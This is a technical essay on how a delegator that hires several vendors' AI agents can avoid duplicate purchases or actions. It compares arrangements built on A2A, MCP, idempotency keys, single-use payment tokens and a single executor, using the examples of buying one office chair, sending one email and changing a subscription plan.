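An idempotency key stops an executor from repeating its own request. When three vendors' agents each place an order, the shop receives three separate requests, and nothing marks them as the same purchase unless somebody has arranged for that.

Suppose a delegator wants one office chair of a particular model, for at most €250 including delivery, and hires agents from vendors A, B and C. How many chairs arrive depends mainly on how the delegator divides the work.

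The delegator can reach the vendors through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for handing tasks to agents whose inner workings the sender can't see. The delegator's software sends a message, and the vendor's server usually answers with a task and an ID that the software can use to follow or cancel it. The current major version, 1.0, dates from about March 2026, judging by the release dates for the standard and its software kits in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

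### The first agent to finish wins

In this arrangement, all three agents try to buy the chair, and the delegator cancels the other two as soon as one reports success. MapReduce handles its backup copies similarly, but a copy that doesn't finish first leaves behind only a temporary file.

The cancellation may come too late. Under A2A, the vendor's server tries to cancel a task but may not succeed. If the task has already ended, the server returns `TaskNotCancelableError`. The delegator should follow up on that error because another chair may be on its way, although a failed task produces the same error. The standard's section on cancelling doesn't mention undoing anything the agent has already done. If agent B clicks "Place order" and then stops, its task can show as cancelled even though the order still stands.

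As a rough estimate of how often this might happen, suppose each agent places its order at a random moment within the same ten minutes, and there is a delay between the first order and the delegator stopping the other two agents. If the delay is a fraction w of the ten minutes, the chance that neither of them orders during it is (1 − w)³. With a 30-second delay, w is 0.05, and the delegator gets more than one chair about 14 percent of the time. With a two-minute delay, this rises to 49 percent. Two minutes is plausible for browser agents, because the first agent to order has to read the confirmation page and write its report before the delegator can cancel the others.

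Even when only one chair arrives, the losing agents may leave full baskets, new customer accounts and stock held in unfinished checkouts. Some of this is easy to clear up. For example, Adyen, a payment processor, lets an agent's software cancel a checkout session, which releases the reserved stock. A bigger drawback is that nobody compares the three choices, so an agent that quickly orders the wrong colour beats a slower one that would have ordered the right colour.

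### A second vendor takes over

The delegator could instead hire only A and call in B if A stops responding. This costs less, since usually only one agent is needed. But A's silence is as ambiguous as a timeout from a shop, because A may have already ordered or may still do so. B is less able to check than an executor retrying its own request, because B may not know which shop A chose and probably can't log in to A's account.

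Sending A the message again can lead to extra purchases. According to A2A, sending a message "MAY be idempotent", and agents may use the `messageId`, a label on each message, to detect duplicates. Both are optional, so a vendor that ignores the label still complies with the standard, and its agent might buy a chair for each copy of the message.

Some vendors promise to handle duplicate messages. Clix's *Advanced Features* describes an A2A service that returns its saved response if the same message arrives twice with the same label. If the label is the same but the content has changed, or if the original request is still running, the service returns a conflict error. The delegator has to look up what each vendor promises, and Clix's check covers only messages sent to Clix. If the delegator forwards the message to B with the same label, B's server starts work because it has no record of that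 label.

Querying a task's status is safer than sending the message again. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, which Ghumare points out helps a client that has lost a task's ID. A delegator can easily end up without the ID, because in the core standard the vendor's server creates it, and the delegator never learns it if the first reply gets lost. EMQX describes a variant for message brokers in which the requester creates the ID instead. Older systems may not offer the list. For example, MuleSoft's connector moved from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 only in August 2026, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

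If A's server replies that it can't find the task, the delegator still doesn't know whether A has bought a chair. Under A2A, that error can mean that the ID is invalid or expired, or that the agent finished the task and the server has since deleted the record. Ghumare warns that the software kit's default task store is in memory and loses everything when the server restarts. A's agent could order the chair just before its server crashes, and the restarted server would have no record of the task.

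The delegator should therefore take away A's ability to pay before B starts. Engineers call this fencing. If A has a card number that the delegator controls, the delegator blocks that number, waits for the bank to confirm the block and checks for a charge. If there is no charge, B gets a new card number.

An expiring payment authorization can also prevent a late charge, without a block. Li showed that waiting before a retry works only if there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. An authorization that expires at 10:30 sets such a limit for the payment, if the processor checks the time when it makes the charge. After 10:30, the delegator can look for a charge (allowing for any lag in the bank's records) and bring in B if there isn't one. A may still have left an unpaid order at a shop, which someone should cancel.

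### One key for all three vendors

Now suppose all three agents order from one shop that accepts idempotency keys. The delegator creates the key `chair-7f3a` and tells every vendor to send it with the order. If all the details match, the shop places one order and returns that order to the other two agents. All three report success, and one chair arrives.

The next table shows what happens if agent C chooses a different delivery option.

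| Request | Key | Delivery | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | `chair-7f3a` | Standard | Places an order |
| From B | `chair-7f3a` | Standard | Returns A's order |
| From C | `chair-7f3a` | Express | Rejects the request |
| From C again | `chair-7f3a-2` | Express | Places another order |

C's first request fails because the shop follows Stripe's rule, which rejects a key that was already used if the request details have changed. Adyen does the same for agents' payment requests and calls the error `idempotency_conflict`. The rule is sensible, since the shop can't tell which version the customer wants. But C still has no order, and sending the request with a new key would avoid the error.

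The delegator could prevent this by specifying every detail in advance, down to the spelling of the address. But then the vendors would have nothing to decide, so there would be little reason to hire three of them.

**The key also has to reach the shop unchanged.** The delegator has to create it, because three vendors that each create their own keys will place three orders. Each vendor then has to pass it on, but an agent that clicks through the website can't do so, because an ordinary checkout page has no field for a key. The vendor's software might also attach its own key to every request.

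The same problem arises if the agents use the shop's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The July 28, 2026 version of *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) doesn't include an idempotency key in its rules for calling a tool, so the shop has to add one to its own tool as an ordinary argument. The number that MCP puts on each request can't replace the key, because it must change when a tool needs more information and the client repeats the request with the answer.

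MCP's idempotent hint doesn't help either, because it covers only repeated calls with the same arguments. The July version also requires clients to treat all such hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A shared label, such as a basket ID, prevents duplicates only if the service uses it to reject repeats. Model Context Protocol suggests that a shop's `create_basket` tool return a basket ID for the agent to use in later calls, because MCP has no session that connects one call to the next. Three agents working separately would create three baskets. If the delegator instead creates one basket and gives all three agents its ID, each agent may still add a chair, leaving three chairs in the basket.

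If one vendor's agent joins late, the shop may no longer recognise the key. *ACP*, a page from the payments company xpay, mentions an issue requesting guidance on how long keys should last under one standard for agents' purchases.

Even if every vendor handles the shared key correctly, the delegator gets whichever order arrives first. If speed is unrelated to accuracy, that order is no more likely to be right than a single agent's, so the delegator loses the benefit of a vote. Sharing a key still protects the delegator when some agents fail to order, but not when the first order to arrive is for the wrong thing.

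### Three shops

The agents may also choose different shops, which helps if one is out of stock or another charges less. But a key prevents duplicate orders only within the service that recorded it. If A, B and C send `chair-7f3a` to three shops, the key is new to each shop, so each creates an order.

Three chairs arrive, though each shop has one order with correct details and each vendor's agent can truthfully report that it bought one chair. An agent that checks its own order will find nothing wrong. To detect the duplicates, the delegator has to compare all three reports or look at the card statement.

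The delegator then has two chairs to return, perhaps to shops with different deadlines and return fees. Different parties may handle the refunds even when the purchases go through an AI company. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, each merchant and its payment processor still handle refunds and disputed charges.

Since the three orders have no shop or vendor in common, the delegator needs a check that all of them have to pass. For a purchase, the obvious place for that check is the payment.

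### A payment that works once

If a delegator gives three people one banknote to share, only one of them can spend it. A card number is easy to copy, so a bank or payment processor has to record its first use and decline the next charge.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) includes a payment of this kind. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes it as an open standard for purchases by AI agents, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) dates the first version to September 29, 2025, and xpay mentions later changes dated January 16, 2026. Software sends the card details and an "allowance" to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a token that the merchant can charge. The table applies the fields from Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* to the chair.

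| Field in the allowance | Value for the chair | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `one_time` | Another charge with the same token |
| `max_amount` | 25000, which is €250 in cents | A more expensive chair, or two €240 chairs in one order |
| `merchant_id` | The chosen shop | A purchase from another shop |
| `checkout_session_id` | The chosen checkout | An order from another agent's basket |
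| `expires_at` | Half an hour from now | A late order |

A single-use token doesn't by itself limit the delegator to one purchase. According to OpenAI, buyers save their payment method in ChatGPT, so the AI company already has the card. According to Checkout.com's reference page for the *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, AI platforms create the tokens. If a buyer has saved the same card with three such vendors, each can obtain a valid token, and the three tokens will pay for three chairs.

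The delegator therefore has to keep the card away from the vendors and request only one token, for the chosen checkout. An idempotency key helps here because the delegator's own software makes the request. If the reply is lost, the software repeats the request with the same key, and Adyen returns the original response. If the software mistakenly uses that key to request a token for another shop, Adyen rejects the request. This protection doesn't extend beyond the processor, and OpenAI notes that merchants use their own processors.

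The ordering step also needs an idempotency key. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) description of checkout, the server returns the request's idempotency key "if provided". That wording allows requests without a key, so the executor should always send one and check that the shop honours it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts from the buyer's permission. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned overview and so a weak source, describes AP2 as an extension of A2A and MCP that adds payment "mandates" and leaves moving the money to existing payment systems. Ghumare explains that payment authorization is separate from A2A, so using A2A doesn't give a delegator a single-use payment.

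A mandate records what the buyer has authorised. If it is digitally signed, anyone can verify the signature, but the signature is equally valid on every copy. Before relying on AP2 to prevent duplicates, a delegator should find out who records that a mandate has been used, and whether that party would reject a second use at a different shop.

A delegator who can't issue such tokens may be able to get a virtual card from a bank, with limits on the total amount and the number of charges. Both limits are needed because a €250 limit blocks a second chair at €240 but allows two chairs at €120. However, the limit on the number of charges can block a legitimate order, for example if the shop makes a small test charge first or charges separately for two deliveries.

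The limit applies only to orders that use that card. An agent could still order on invoice or use another card saved in the shop account. The delegator has to block those payment methods so that every order is subject to the limit.

A single-use payment also guarantees at most one paid order, but it doesn't guarantee that the chair will arrive. The shop might take the money and then crash before recording the order, and a retry would fail because the token is already spent. The executor therefore has to check both the charge and the order before it decides whether the purchase succeeded.

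### Three quotes and one buyer

In the last arrangement, the agents return quotes, each with a shop, a product code, a total price and a delivery date. The delegator compares the quotes, and a single executor buys the chair. The delegator chooses before anyone has paid, so all three agents' research can improve the choice.

As with a vote on proposals, only the executor should be able to place the order. The read-only hint in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't enforce this, but the protocol allows a server to offer different tools depending on the caller's authorization. A delegator who runs the server could offer only `get_quote` to the vendors' logins, and both `get_quote` and `place_order` to the executor's. The MCP blog also distinguishes hints from contracts. If a protection depends on a label being true, the authorization system or other software should enforce it instead.

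The delegator could also let the agents go as far as the checkout and stop. Version 1.0 of A2A has a state called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, for an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval to continue. All three agents could pause in that state with a chair in the basket. The delegator would then compare the actual totals, authorise one payment and cancel the other two tasks.

Ghumare explains that entering this state doesn't authorise anything, and that an agent must not assume a credential given during one pause covers later requests. The credential should also travel over a separate channel, since every agent in a chain can read what passes along it. Opening a checkout with each vendor gives the delegator more accurate prices than quotes do, but the three open checkouts may reserve three chairs. The purchase also depends on the winning vendor's agent, so the payment token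 needs tight limits.

The executor can still buy two chairs if it acts twice on the same notification. A2A lets a vendor's server notify the delegator when a task changes, and Ghumare notes that the standard allows duplicate notifications. If every "quote ready" notification starts a comparison and a purchase, a duplicate could start a second comparison and purchase. The executor should record that it has begun buying the chair before it contacts the shop, and ignore later notifications for the same task.

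**Falling back to the next-best quote** is more dangerous. If the executor orders from the cheapest shop, gets a timeout and turns to the next one, this is a takeover between shops, and the first order may still go through. The executor should retry the first shop with the same key until it knows whether the order went through. It can move on once it confirms that the payment authorization expired unused.

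The table compares the five arrangements, assuming that each vendor's agent orders no more than one chair and that nothing limits payment.

| Arrangement | Most chairs that can arrive | What decides which chair | Likely leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to finish wins | Three | The agents' speed | Surplus orders and abandoned baskets |
| B takes over from A | Two | Whether A is really finished | A task at A whose outcome nobody knows |
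| Shared key at one shop | Three | The first request to arrive, if the key works | Rejected orders and misleading reports of failure |
| Three shops | Three | Nothing, since every order stands | Two returns to different shops |
| Three quotes, one executor | Two, if the executor changes shops too soon | The delegator's comparison | Unused quotes and perhaps held stock |

A single payment authorization lowers the maximum to one paid chair in every arrangement. In a takeover, this holds only if A's authorization is no longer usable when B receives its own. In the first four arrangements, the delegator still gets whichever chair a fast or lucky agent chose.

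### An email and a change of plan

Most emails don't involve a payment, so the delegator needs another point that every message must pass through. If three agents are asked to tell the finance department about the chair, that point can be one outgoing mail account that the delegator controls. The agents submit drafts, and a program with the account's password sends one of them.

The program should label the task, for example as "chair notice", and allow one message per label. Unlike a service that follows Stripe's rules, it has to recognise differently worded drafts as the same intended message. A fixed list of recipients and attachments restricts what that message can do, as the upper limit does for the payment.

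This also works if B takes over from A. If A resumes and submits its draft after B's has been sent, the program sees that the label has already been used and holds A's draft back. The program should mark the label as used before it contacts the mail server. If the server's reply is lost, a person should decide what to do, as with a card payment that accepts no key. An agent with its own email address still bypasses the program.

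For a change to an account, the wording of the instruction may matter more than the arrangement. Suppose the office subscribes to a design program with four plans (Basic, Pro, Business and Enterprise) and wants to move from Basic to Pro.

| | Instruction: "set the plan to Pro" | Instruction: "upgrade one level" |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Basic | Basic |
| After A | Pro | Pro |
| After B | Pro | Business |
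| After C | Pro | Enterprise |

"Set the plan to Pro" specifies the result, so the agents can repeat it in any order without a shared key. The delegator should convert relative instructions to this form before sending them. As with a late change of delivery address, a slow agent's request could still overwrite a deliberate change made in the meantime. Adding the condition "only if the plan is now Basic" prevents this in most cases, but not if the office has since gone back to Basic.

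The service also has to offer an action that matches the instruction. If its only tool is `upgrade_plan`, an agent told to set the plan to Pro has to read the current plan and then upgrade. Three agents could all read "Basic" before any of them acts, and their combined upgrades would put the office on Enterprise. An idempotent hint on that tool would be false, since calling it again with the same arguments moves the account up another level.

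A single-use payment token may not stop those extra upgrades, because subscription services often charge a card already on file. Only the executor's login should therefore have permission to change the plan.
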